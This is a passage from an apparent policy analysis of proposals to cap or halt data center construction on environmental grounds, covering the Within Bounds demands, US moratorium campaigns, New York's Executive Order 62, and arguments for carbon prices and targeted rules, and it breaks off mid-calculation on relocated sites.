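The Coalition's work could make AI's footprint much easier to measure, and any later regulation would need those measurements. So far there is little sign that the work has reduced the total footprint. Researchers who spent years asking for voluntary disclosure had already found that few developers provide it.

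### The demands in *Within Bounds*

Five groups wrote the competing statement, *Within Bounds* (2025): the Green Screen Coalition, the Green Web Foundation, Beyond Fossil Fuels, Aspiration and the critical infrastructure lab. It had over 90 signatories on February 5, according to the Green Screen Coalition, and later more than 130, according to Coding Rights. They included Amnesty International, several national branches of Friends of the Earth, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The French research institute Inria and the nonprofit Climate Change AI signed the statement and also joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, so at least some organizations saw no conflict between the two.

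According to the Green Web Foundation's *Within Bounds*, the authors planned to hand the statement to the organizers and speak at the summit's Forum on Sustainable AI. Its 15 demands fall into five groups:

- **Phase out fossil fuels.** Companies should run data centers, including backup generators, entirely on local renewable power, and pay for new supply rather than buy up what exists. They should stop relying on offsets, and end contracts that supply AI to the oil and gas industry.
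- **Computing within limits.** Governments should cap data centers' energy demand, protect water and land that people need, and ban hardware designed to wear out early. Operators should schedule heavy computation for times when renewable power is plentiful.
- **Responsible supply chains.** Companies should reach 100% renewable energy across their supply chains by 2030, including at chip factories, and ensure that mining does not harm local people.
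- **Equitable participation.** Affected communities should take part in decisions well before a project starts, and governments should stop treating climate protest as a crime.
- **Transparency.** Operators should publish each site's energy use, water use and fuel mix, disclose the expected impacts before they build, and report on the hardware from manufacture to disposal.

The Coalition's program overlaps with the transparency demands but not with the demand about oil and gas. The French oil and gas company TotalEnergies was a member by mid-2026. The signatories would also reject part of Macron's pitch, because France's electricity is clean mainly due to nuclear power, which they call "largely a dangerous distraction". They cite the long wait for small reactors and the risks of restarting closed plants.

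The Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds* demands a limit in one sentence: "Governments should place moratoria or caps on the energy demand of data centres." The demand covers every data center, including those that handle email or hospital records, so governments would not have to separate AI from other computing. It doesn't restrict model size or training compute.

The signatories give no figure, start date or minimum site size. They don't say whether each country should have its own cap, or whether existing sites would have to cut back. A moratorium could also differ a good deal from a cap. If a country's data centers use 10 terawatt-hours a year, a moratorium on growth would hold their use at 10, while a cap might be set at 8 or 15.

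The demand is also conditional. The signatories write that AI infrastructure must be limited if it "cannot grow sustainably", and that other uses should have priority where demands on energy are extremely high. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since backed other parts of the statement. UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he asked major AI companies to disclose their full impacts and power all data centers with renewables by 2030. He did not ask governments to impose a cap.

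### From planetary boundaries to a cap

Scientists led by Johan Rockström introduced planetary boundaries in 2009, for nine Earth processes that include biodiversity as well as climate and fresh water. The signatories of *Within Bounds* don't set out their argument formally, but it seems to run like this:

1. Human activity has already crossed several of these boundaries, so total pressure has to fall.
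2. Data centers add to the pressure, and AI is making them grow quickly.
3. Greater efficiency reduces the impact of each computation, but the boundaries concern the total.
4. Therefore, if data centers can't grow without adding to the total, governments must limit them.

The third step explains why the signatories want an absolute limit rather than an efficiency standard. But turning a boundary into a limit on computing takes more than the boundary itself:

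- computing allowed = (global budget × sector's share) ÷ impact per unit of computing

Earth scientists can estimate the global budget, and engineers can measure the impact per unit. Neither can say what the sector's share should be.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and must cut that to 20 billion. Data centers emit 200 million tonnes, or 0.5% of the total, and account for 1% of the world's economic output. How much they may emit then depends on the rule for dividing up the 20 billion tonnes.

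| Rule for dividing the budget | Allowance (million tonnes) | Change from today |
|---|---|---|
| Share of current emissions | 100 | −50% |
| Share of economic output | 200 | none |
| Essential uses first, if they need 19.95 billion tonnes | at most 50 | −75% or more |
| Essential uses first, if they need all 20 billion | 0 | −100% |

All four rows stay within the same boundary. Sharing by current emissions favors industries that already pollute heavily and leaves little room for new ones. Sharing by economic output favors profitable industries, whether or not people need what they make. Putting essential uses first is closest to the view of the signatories, who want schools, hospitals, households and the electrification of heating and transport to have priority. That doesn't settle how AI ranks against aviation, cement or video streaming. It also isn't obvious where to count a data center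 that both analyzes hospital scans and generates advertisements.

If the budget were first divided among countries, perhaps by population, each government would still have to divide its share among industries, and somebody would have to decide whether a French site with American customers counts against France's share or that of the United States.

Even an agreed share of emissions for data centers would not produce the energy cap the signatories want, because the amount of energy allowed would depend on how clean the power was. With an emissions allowance of 100 million tonnes, data centers could use about 290 terawatt-hours at the average US emissions rate, or about 5,100 at the French rate. With completely clean power, the climate boundary would restrict only the emissions from making the equipment and buildings.

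The case for capping energy therefore rests on the scarcity of clean power, an argument the signatories make. Suppose a country adds 10 terawatt-hours of clean electricity a year, and its new heat pumps and electric cars need 8. If data centers take 6, the country is 4 short and will probably burn gas to make up the difference. National emissions would then rise, even though data center operators could report that they use clean electricity.

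The signatories' first group of demands would largely solve this, because companies would have to add enough new renewable supply to cover their own use. A strict cap would then bring little further benefit for the climate. Supporters of a cap could answer that wind and solar projects compete for land, equipment and grid connections, so supply that looks new may have displaced another project. That is plausible, and it gives a government reason to keep a cap in reserve while it checks whether the supply is really new.

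Water is easier to divide because a river basin has a measurable flow and usually an authority that already grants rights to use it. Officials can therefore refuse a data center without working out AI's fair share of the planet's fresh water.

The lack of a rule doesn't prevent a cap on energy either. Governments set national climate targets without agreeing on a formula for fairness, and a parliament could choose a figure for data centers in the same way. A carbon price would avoid the need to choose a figure, because companies would bid for the right to emit. But a parliament that picks a number is making a political judgment about what electricity should be used for, which the science of planetary boundaries can't settle.

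Freezing construction also avoids calculating a share, since the limit becomes roughly what data centers use today. In the invented example, they would stay at 200 million tonnes, twice what a rule based on current emissions would give them. A freeze is a much simpler way to gain time than dividing a global budget. American campaign groups asked Congress for a national moratorium later in 2025.

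## The campaign to halt data center construction

Food & Water Watch, a US environmental group, called in October 2025 for a halt to all new data centers, and was probably the first national organization to do so. In December it sent Congress a letter making the same demand, with more than 230 signatories. A second letter in June 2026 had over 520. Congress hasn't passed a moratorium, but one state and many towns and counties have adopted their own.

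### The two letters and the campaign's report

More than 230 groups, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility, signed the first letter, which called for a national moratorium on approving and building data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted" (Food & Water Watch, *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2025). They blamed data centers for fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and rising electricity prices. Food & Water Watch projected that AI data centers could use 300 terawatt-hours of electricity and 720 billion gallons of cooling water a year by 2028.

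The second letter repeats most of this but asks for a halt only to new hyperscale data centers, not smaller sites. According to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the letter's signatories also complain about AI itself, citing "lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration". On the same day, a new national coalition began supporting local and state campaigns.

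Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (March 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. On climate, the group argues that data centers are keeping old coal plants open and prompting utilities to build new gas plants. In 2025, power companies in PJM, the largest US grid region, postponed or canceled 60% of scheduled retirements of oil, gas and coal plants.

The group says that utilities often spread the cost of new power lines and power plants over all their customers, so families help pay for equipment that a data center needs. Average residential electricity prices rose 31% between 2020 and 2025, compared with 4% in the previous five years. The group says extra demand can raise prices but doesn't attribute the whole rise to data centers.

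Many companies now offer to supply their own power, which Food & Water Watch calls a "delusion". A wind farm that serves a data center can't also replace a gas plant on the grid. If an existing power plant leaves the grid to supply a data center directly, the remaining customers have to pay for the lines it used to help fund. The utility Exelon estimated that exempting one 480 MW customer from grid charges would cost households $121 million a year, or about $26 each.

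The report ends with five demands:

- an immediate moratorium at federal, state and local level
- rules for data centers that fully protect people and the environment
- rules for AI, covering jobs, copyright, privacy, children and deepfakes, among other things
- no federal or state laws that override local control
- no public subsidies for AI data centers

### Why they want a halt before the rules

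Supporters of a halt usually argue first that companies can propose sites faster than officials can study them. In New York, requests to connect projects to the grid totaled nearly 12,000 MW by May 2026, and more than 8,000 MW of that had arrived in 2025. An environmental review can easily take a year, and rules based on it take longer.

Rules passed late may also miss the most important projects, because lawmakers often exempt those already under way. Our Revolution, a progressive group that helped launch the new coalition, warns that projects approved now could "lock us into decades of higher costs and greater climate risks".

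The climate case for a short halt to data center construction depends mainly on what governments do with the time. Suppose a utility plans a 1,000 MW gas plant for a data center. If the plant runs at 60% of capacity and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, it will emit about 2.1 million tonnes a year, or 63 million over 30 years. If a one-year moratorium leads to a rule that requires new clean power instead, the moratorium avoids nearly all of those emissions. If no rule follows and the utility builds the same plant a year late, the moratorium mostly postpones them. Even a 10% chance of the rule would avoid about 6.3 million tonnes on average, three times what the plant emits in a year.

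A halt that lasts until rules exist also gives companies a reason to help pass some. Without a halt, they can keep building while lawmakers argue, so they benefit from delay. MediaJustice, another signatory, wants moratoria to last "until communities have the power, protections, and accountability they deserve".

This works less well if the halt has a fixed end date, because companies can wait for it to expire. But a halt with no end date gives opponents of all data centers a reason to block any compromise. Some campaigners want to leave open the possibility of a permanent halt. Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch said the national agenda should let people consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly.

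The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, argues for national action in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, part of a policy toolkit. It points out that one town's data center can raise electricity bills across a whole region, and that a developer refused in one district may turn to the next. It recommends a "time-bound" national moratorium during which states, local governments and utility regulators would write rules, and it wants any federal law to let them set stricter standards.

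### The spread of local moratoria

In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, became the first US city to adopt a one-year moratorium on data centers, according to Food & Water Watch. More than 5,500 residents had opposed a project whose eventual user the developer never named. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that a year later, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Officials mostly intended the pauses to last only while they wrote standards.

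Published totals vary, partly because they count different things. Deseret News (2026) cites a tracker that listed 69 jurisdictions with active moratoria in April 2026, most lasting six to 12 months, and four with permanent bans. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, counted 54 local moratoria in a July report cited by S&P Global. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

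*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives a far higher figure of 632 jurisdictions, based on records of local government meetings. It comes from a company that sells such tracking. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 measures, but its total also covers solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. The lower counts are safer as a minimum, and all the sources show that local moratoria became common during 2026.

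Local governments have made different choices. Huron County, Michigan, approved a three-year moratorium, while Cheyenne, Wyoming, rejected a one-year pause after a long public hearing, News From The States reported.

### Maine's veto

By June 2026, 14 states had considered a moratorium on data center construction, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in New York. Some bills set a minimum size, which ranged from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin. A moratorium with a 100 MW minimum would affect only very large data centers, but one with a 1 MW minimum would also cover many ordinary ones.

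Maine's legislature was the first to pass a bill to halt data center construction. The bill would have applied to data centers of more than 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

### New York's order and the Act awaiting signature

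New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, after cutting the proposed halt from three years to one. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it. On July 14 she instead issued Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium in the country.

The order works through environmental permits. It tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing applications to build or expand large data centers. ISOC LIVE, in *New York State E.O. 62*, and DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) set out its terms. It stops a project only if all of these are true:

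1. The data center uses, or could use, at least 50 MW. Buildings on the same or adjoining sites count together.
2. It needs a permit that the department has discretion to refuse.
3. The department had not declared the application complete before July 14.
4. The site is not mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

The order covers two adjoining 30 MW buildings but not two in different towns. It doesn't affect permits from local governments, so a town can keep reviewing a project while the state application is on hold. The order exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium for academic research in the state.

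The halt ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, submits a final environmental review. The review must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities, and the agency must take public comments and hold a hearing. Hochul said the pause would last up to a year. In her *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Anna Kelles, a state assemblymember who has sponsored moratorium legislation, welcomed the decision to tie the halt to the review.

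Agencies also have to consider longer-term rules during the pause. One possibility is requiring data centers to contribute to a fund for grid improvements and new clean power. The Department of Environmental Conservation has a year to report on whether its water rules reflect the demands of large users.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) would cover smaller sites than the order does and add more permanent rules. The table compares the two.

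| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size for the halt | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Projects that can continue | Application complete before July 14, 2026 | Construction started by the date the halt takes effect |
| End of the halt | When the final review is submitted | After one year |
| Environmental study | Must be finished to end the halt | Due within 18 months of the Act becoming law |
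| Costs of serving data centers | Agencies consider new charges | Utilities must assign them to large data centers |

The order is stricter for some projects, and the Act is stricter for others. If a developer had a complete application in July but hadn't started building, the order lets the project continue, while the Act could stop it. If construction had started but the developer still needed a permit and the application for it was incomplete, the order holds up that permit, while the Act would not.

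If the Act's moratorium took effect on signing, permits could resume six months before the environmental report was due. The order avoids this gap, though a late review would extend the pause beyond the year Hochul promised. The Act is stronger in that its rules on electricity and water costs would outlast the halt.

Hochul won re-election in November 2026. By December 2, she had neither signed nor vetoed the Act. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that it was still on its way to her desk. More than 100 people urged her to sign it on December 2, according to a Food & Water Watch release carried by Targeted News Service.

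The order's direct effect on the US industry is probably modest. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 MW of data centers operating at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The effect on future construction in New York could be much larger, because the state had only four hyperscale sites and applications were pending for 39 more.

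The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". Food & Water Watch answers such arguments by saying that even the largest data centers usually employ fewer than 150 permanent workers, a figure that leaves out the construction jobs the union is mainly concerned about. Food & Water Watch also wants a longer halt, closer to the three years it first proposed.

### The November 2026 votes

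Voters supported limits on data centers in 40 of the 41 local contests held on November 3. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review for industrial projects. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the results compiled for Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, and Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports the same total.

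Voters approved 27 measures and defeated 13 that favored data centers. The approved measures included five full bans, 12 partial bans and only three temporary moratoria, all in Maine towns. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers using more than 25 MW. Grove City, also in Ohio, required a public vote on any development using more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

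These voters often went further than the officials who had adopted short pauses to write rules. A ban has to be justified by a reason to think that no acceptable rules would be enough, at least for that place, rather than by regulators' need for time.

The results are less informative about the country as a whole, because Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests and measures tend to reach the ballot where a proposed project has already caused a dispute. Nine of the 40 results were advisory. But in a statewide poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction, so support there went well beyond the towns that voted.

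### Earlier restrictions in Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

Governments abroad had already tried pauses, and most replaced them with conditions on new sites. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity. It lifted the halt in 2022 and invited companies to compete for limited capacity under strict efficiency requirements. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four operators, and in 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more.

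In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers for a year. Amsterdam then allowed them only in designated areas, with limits on growth and a minimum standard of energy efficiency. The city has since tightened its policy again.

Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped offering new connections to data centers in the Dublin area from about 2022 because the local grid was short of capacity, though there was never a formal ban. In December 2025, the national regulator allowed new connections again under a policy that requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand and to get most of their electricity from new renewable sources in Ireland.

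These cases support the American campaigners' claim that a halt can lead to rules and that companies will accept conditions to build again. They are weaker support for a permanent limit on AI, because Singapore and Amsterdam acted before the generative AI boom, and all three places were short of land or grid capacity for data centers of any kind.

### The reasons opponents give

About seven in ten Americans told Gallup in March 2026 that they opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). The question specified AI, so the results don't show how many of these opponents would accept a data center that processed bank records or streamed video instead.

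Surveys that ask people why they oppose data centers, including Gallup's, suggest that resource use matters most. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) reports that an earlier poll by the news outlet Heatmap found water and electricity use to be the most persuasive arguments against data centers. People may worry about electricity use because of their bills, the climate or both, so this answer doesn't show how many were thinking about emissions.

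*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted Reddit posts against data centers into four themes by the words they used. The largest theme, with 104 posts (42.8%), was about water and electricity as scarce resources. Political opposition accounted for 31 posts (12.8%), including some about Senator Sanders' call to pause AI data centers. The dangers of AI itself did not form a separate theme. Reddit users aren't representative of voters, and the themes overlap, since "electricity" was a leading word in three of them.

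Campaigners give much the same reasons but put more emphasis on climate. In a letter to Hochul the day before her order, groups organized by Food & Water Watch (2026) listed energy demand, grid reliability, bills, fossil fuel pollution, water, land and noise. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the November votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to years of work by Black environmental organizers.

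How closely a reason is tied to AI varies a good deal:

| Reason | Connection to AI |
|---|---|
| Water | Cooling and power generation use water whatever the computers are doing. AI matters because it increases the number and size of sites. |
| Bills | Any large new user can raise grid costs. Campaigners blame AI for the sudden growth in demand. |
| Noise | It comes from cooling equipment and generators, and AI is rarely part of the complaint. |
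| Climate | Emissions depend on the electricity supply. Campaigners often cite AI as the reason for new gas plants. |
| Jobs, deepfakes and harm to children | These concern AI directly, and would remain if every site used clean power and no water. |

Food & Water Watch devotes a chapter of its March report to the last group, but only one of its five demands is for general rules on AI. New York's Act requires the state's environmental report to address nine subjects, including electricity, electronic waste and tax breaks, but not AI's effect on society.

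Maine's vetoed bill, New York's Act and order, and the bans in Ohio all apply to sites, usually according to how much power they use. None limits the size of a model or the computation used to train it. Vermont's proposed moratorium is aimed more directly at AI because it singles out AI data centers of 100 MW or more, but it still limits buildings. The two letters to Congress also ask for limits on construction, even though their signatories describe the AI boom as the cause. Unusually, the federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez makes the end of its halt depend on legislation about the dangers of AI.

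A power threshold is a rough way to single out frontier AI. New York's order would stop a 60 MW site that streams video, but not a 49 MW site that trains models. At the power use and speed assumed earlier for Olmo 3's chips, the 49 MW site could run about 39,000 chips and complete a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

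## The case for targeted rules instead of limits

Many critics of data center moratoria accept that data centers harm the environment. They want governments to charge for the harm or regulate it directly, and then let companies build as much as they choose. They reject the claim that milder measures are bound to fail, and many also doubt that a limit on building would reduce the harm.

They disagree about what to do instead. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) is closest to the campaigners' position. It accepts temporary moratoria if officials use the time to gather data and negotiate with companies, but warns against long-term bans. It favors reporting requirements, agreements that secure benefits for host communities, and enforceable protection for households' electricity bills.

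The academic Holly Buck objects to a moratorium from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls one "a massive strategic blunder for the Left" that would probably concentrate wealth further. *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (Taylor and Levin, 2026) rejects Buck's argument, summarizing it as a fear that poor people would lose the benefits of AI tools. A halt could also enrich the companies that already own data centers by making computing power scarcer.

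Free-market critics want less regulation than Brookings or Buck. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) opposes prescriptive mandates as well as moratoria, arguing that officials can't know the right technical response in advance. It prefers to rely on prices, which let companies, utilities and households each adjust to scarcity. Schrager, though, allows in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* that some rules may be prudent.

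### The same standard for every industry

In *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, an article in an undergraduate ethics journal, Macdonald (2026) argues that regulators should hold AI to the same standard as other technologies. By Macdonald's figures, data centers and cryptocurrencies together account for about 2% of world energy demand, while cattle farming causes 41% of deforestation. A principle strict enough to stop data centers would therefore also require rationing meat and flights. Macdonald acknowledges that some people would accept such rationing, but most supporters of a moratorium haven't proposed it.

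The 2% is a share of electricity, which is only part of the energy people use, so the share of the world's energy is even smaller than Macdonald says. But it is growing. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950, or 3% of world electricity, in 2030. The share is already much larger in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 4.7% in 2024 and forecasts 11.8% for 2030, with data centers accounting for a third of the growth in demand between those years.

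AI's small share of the contribution to climate change is also a weak defense. Macdonald compares AI to a housemate who takes one doughnut from a box of twenty. The owner loses little, but if twenty housemates reason this way, the box is empty. Climate change has many causes about as small as AI, and nearly every industry could claim that its share makes little difference.

The equal-standard argument is stronger when it compares tonnes of emissions rather than whole industries. A tonne of CO2 from a data center's power supply does the same harm as a tonne from a steelworks, so an even-handed government would charge the same for both. Nobody would then have to decide whether AI is a large or deserving industry. This version also gives AI no special protection, since a data center would need an air permit for its gas turbines wherever a factory would.

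Campaigners can still defend stricter treatment of new sites. Blocking a new gas plant is usually cheaper than closing an existing one, and pollution laws often set tougher standards for new plants than for old ones. But this argument supports strict standards for all new industrial sites, including data centers that have nothing to do with AI.

### Macdonald's three tests

Macdonald proposes three tests for a moratorium on environmental grounds:

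1. The harm is rivalrous, meaning that AI tangibly worsens climate change or leaves noticeably less of a scarce resource for others.
2. No narrower policy could deal with the harm.
3. The harm will not fade with time.

Macdonald concludes that AI currently fails all three tests. Macdonald also writes that the case for a moratorium must pass "at least one", which suggests that passing any of them would be enough, but that can't be right. A faint hum that lasted forever would pass the permanence test, but nobody would halt an industry over it. A data center that drains a town's lake passes the rivalry test, yet Macdonald's own solution is to divide the water rights between the town and the company.

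The tests are more plausible if a permanent ban must meet all of them. Even then, rivalry depends on where one measures it. Data centers use a tiny share of the world's water, but one of them can take much of a small town's spare supply. Exhaust from gas turbines can make people ill without using up anything scarce.

A temporary halt doesn't need to pass all three. If the harm will fade within a few years, a pause of that length may suit it best. A better policy also doesn't help residents until a government adopts it. Macdonald argues that the mere possibility of other measures postpones the need for a moratorium. Supporters of a short halt would reply that it should last until those measures are in force.

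The argument that AI's harm is temporary is based on gains in efficiency. Macdonald cites a 30-fold fall in the energy used per prompt between 2023 and 2024, but also a projection that total harm will rise into the late 2020s. Even if data centers' emissions later fall, much of the CO2 they emitted earlier will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

None of the tests measures whether a moratorium would work. Even if a harm were rivalrous, permanent and impossible to address with any other policy, a halt would achieve nothing if the same data center opened across the border.

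### The 840,000 cubic meters

To show that AI's water use is not rivalrous, Macdonald says that data centers worldwide consumed 840,000 cubic meters in 2021. Ethiopia withdrew 10.55 billion cubic meters that year, about 12,600 times as much. The data center figure almost certainly covers only one day.

Macdonald took the figure from the consulting firm BCG, which gives 840 million liters and credits the Dutch bank ING. ING's *Growth in water consumption of data centres needs more attention* (2023) gives 840 million liters for 2021 in its text, but the chart beside it is labeled in liters per day. The same article says a mid-sized US data center uses 300,000 gallons a day. Two such sites would use about 830 million liters a year, so 840 million liters can't be the annual total for the world.

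Official US estimates in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) confirm the error. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) gives the direct water consumption in gallons, and the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* gives it in liters.

| Estimate | Million cubic meters a year |
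|---|---|
| World, 2021, as Macdonald gives it | 0.84 |
| World, 2021, reading ING's figure as daily | 307 |
| United States, 2023, direct use only | 66 |
| United States, 2023, water for electricity | 799 |

US data centers alone thus directly consumed almost 80 times Macdonald's figure for the whole world. A UN University estimate reported by Zawya is far higher still, at 4.5 trillion liters (4,500 million cubic meters) worldwide in 2025. It probably also includes the water used to generate the data centers' electricity.

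The correction doesn't overturn Macdonald's point about global water use. People withdraw roughly 4 trillion cubic meters of fresh water a year, and even the UN University estimate of 4.5 billion is only about 0.1% of that. ITIF puts data centers below 1% of US water consumption, including the water used to generate their electricity. But the comparison with Ethiopia fails, because 4.5 billion cubic meters is more than 40% of that country's withdrawals. Neither the global comparison nor the Ethiopian one helps a council decide whether its own wells can supply another site.

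### The direct tools

A carbon price charges for each tonne of CO2, through a tax or through permits that companies buy and sell. A 1 GW data center running at 80% of its capacity uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year. A price of $100 a tonne would add $140 million to its annual electricity bill on a grid that emits 0.2 tonnes per MWh, and $420 million on a grid that emits 0.6 tonnes. The company could therefore avoid up to $280 million a year in carbon charges by choosing the cleaner grid or helping to clean up the other one.

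Sites of that size cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, so the carbon price would probably change the power supply much more than the amount of computing. That would satisfy people who object to the emissions but not those who want less AI. Macdonald worries that a company as rich as Nvidia could absorb the tax. But even a rich company saves money by cutting a tonne of emissions for $60 when the tax is $100, and Nvidia mostly sells chips to the companies that pay the electricity bills.

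Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) proposes taxing AI computation instead. This would let the public share in the profits, but a wind-powered site would pay the same as a coal-powered one unless the rate varied with the power source. The article treats opposition to data centers as "just a starting point", so a tax could accompany local resistance.

Governments can also make new clean supply a condition of connecting to the grid, as Ireland now largely does. Singapore combined the condition with a limit. Beyond the 300 MW in its 2024 plan, it offered 200 MW only to operators that use green energy, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. The condition has to specify clean power. In March 2026 the Trump administration issued a voluntary pledge for developers to bring their own power, to protect other customers' bills. Developers could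 keep that pledge by installing gas turbines, and Ramanan (2026), in *"Bring Your Own Power" Can't Fix Data Centers' Emissions Problem*, warns that without limits on emissions this approach could worsen local air quality.

Separate electricity rates are meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. Regulators put very large users in their own customer class and charge them for the lines and plants that utilities build to serve them. If a utility builds for 500 MW and the data center uses only 250, ordinary rates leave other customers to cover part of the cost, which a minimum payment is meant to prevent. Brookings notes that some companies have promised to pay the costs they create and that a related bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, has advanced in the House of Representatives. These measures cut emissions only if higher rates also reduce demand.

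Water permits can set a limit for each site, but an annual limit is not enough because cooling needs peak in hot weather. A data center that averages 1 million gallons a day might use 3 million on the hottest days. If the town has only 2 million to spare on those days, it has to build new pumps and pipes or ration water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) raises the concern that residents may pay a disproportionate share of the cost of such infrastructure. The AI Now Institute recommends conditional permits that let local governments reject any project that fails their water, energy or air standards.

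Permits for cooling cover only a small part of the water needed to run data centers. In the US estimates, generating their electricity took 12 times as much water as the data centers used directly. ITIF thinks the indirect figure may need adjustment because it leaves out power that companies generate on site or buy under long-term contracts, and more of that power may come from wind and solar. Either way, a cleaner power supply would often save more water than a better cooling system.

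All these tools require data, because a regulator can't tax emissions or cap peak water use without measuring them. Brookings attributes the wide range of current estimates to companies' secrecy. In Memphis, a community organization began monitoring data center pollution itself. Disclosure doesn't directly reduce emissions. Most developers have ignored requests to disclose voluntarily, so governments would probably have to require it.

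### When a limit works better than a price

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when regulators should set a price on pollution and when they should fix the quantity. If they knew exactly what it costs companies to cut pollution, the two would give the same result. The choice matters because they have to guess:

- advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² measures how far off the regulators' estimate of the cost is likely to be. As companies cut more, the cost of cutting another tonne rises at rate c and the benefit falls at rate b. A price works better if c is larger than b, and a limit works better if b is larger.

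Suppose regulators expect the best cut in emissions to be 50 million tonnes, with the last tonne costing $100 to cut. They can require that cut or set a tax of $100 a tonne. Each million tonnes cut raises the cost of cutting the next tonne by $2. If cutting turns out to cost $30 a tonne more than expected, the limit still forces a cut of 50 million tonnes, but companies facing the tax stop at 35 million.

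| | Benefit falls slowly (b = $0.10 per million tonnes) | Benefit falls quickly (b = $10 per million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut, in hindsight | 35.7 million tonnes | 47.5 million tonnes |
| Loss from the tax | $0.5 million | $938 million |
| Loss from the limit | $214 million | $38 million |

Each extra tonne of CO2 from data centers does about the same harm as the one before. That harm depends on what the whole world has emitted over many decades, so a few million tonnes more in one year hardly change it. With water, the harm can rise sharply as more is used. The first gallons that a data center takes from a full aquifer may do little damage, while the last ones dry out the neighbors' wells. Similarly, adding demand to a grid does more harm when the grid is close to a blackout. Officials therefore have good reason to limit water withdrawals or new grid connections in a particular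 place, and a weaker reason to limit the quantity of carbon that data centers emit.

The climate also has thresholds, but they are a reason to set a firm budget for global emissions rather than for data centers alone. Tradable permits would then let the cheapest cuts happen first, wherever they are.

### Why computation and megawatts are poor proxies

Even where a limit works better than a price, it should apply directly to what causes the harm. A cap on training FLOP doesn't account for how much energy each operation uses or how dirty that energy is, and a limit on megawatts still leaves out how dirty the energy is. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* finds that data centers in Europe average 263 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour of computing, and that those in the US and China emit significantly more.

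Suppose a law bans sites of 50 MW or more, and every site runs at 80% of its capacity. The law would allow a 49 MW data center on a grid that emits 0.6 tonnes per MWh, which would emit about 206,000 tonnes a year, but ban a 51 MW one on a grid that emits 0.2 tonnes per MWh, which would emit about 71,000.

The power supply also largely determines long-term emissions. Evolved Energy Research ran 100 scenarios for US data centers and found that their emissions in 2040 could be near today's level or more than 2.5 times as high. The 20 scenarios with the lowest emissions all phase out coal.

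Megawatts make sense as a trigger for an environmental review because officials can read the number in an application before construction starts, and it is the right measure of strain on the local grid. But the number can be several times too high or too low as a measure of climate damage.

### When a blocked data center moves

Imagine that a government blocks the 1 GW site from the carbon price example. On a grid at 0.2 tonnes per MWh, the ban prevents 1.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If the company builds the same site on a grid at 0.6 tonnes, it emits 4.2 million. With p as the chance that the site moves there, the expected change is:

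- change in emissions = (p × 4.2 million) − 1.4 million

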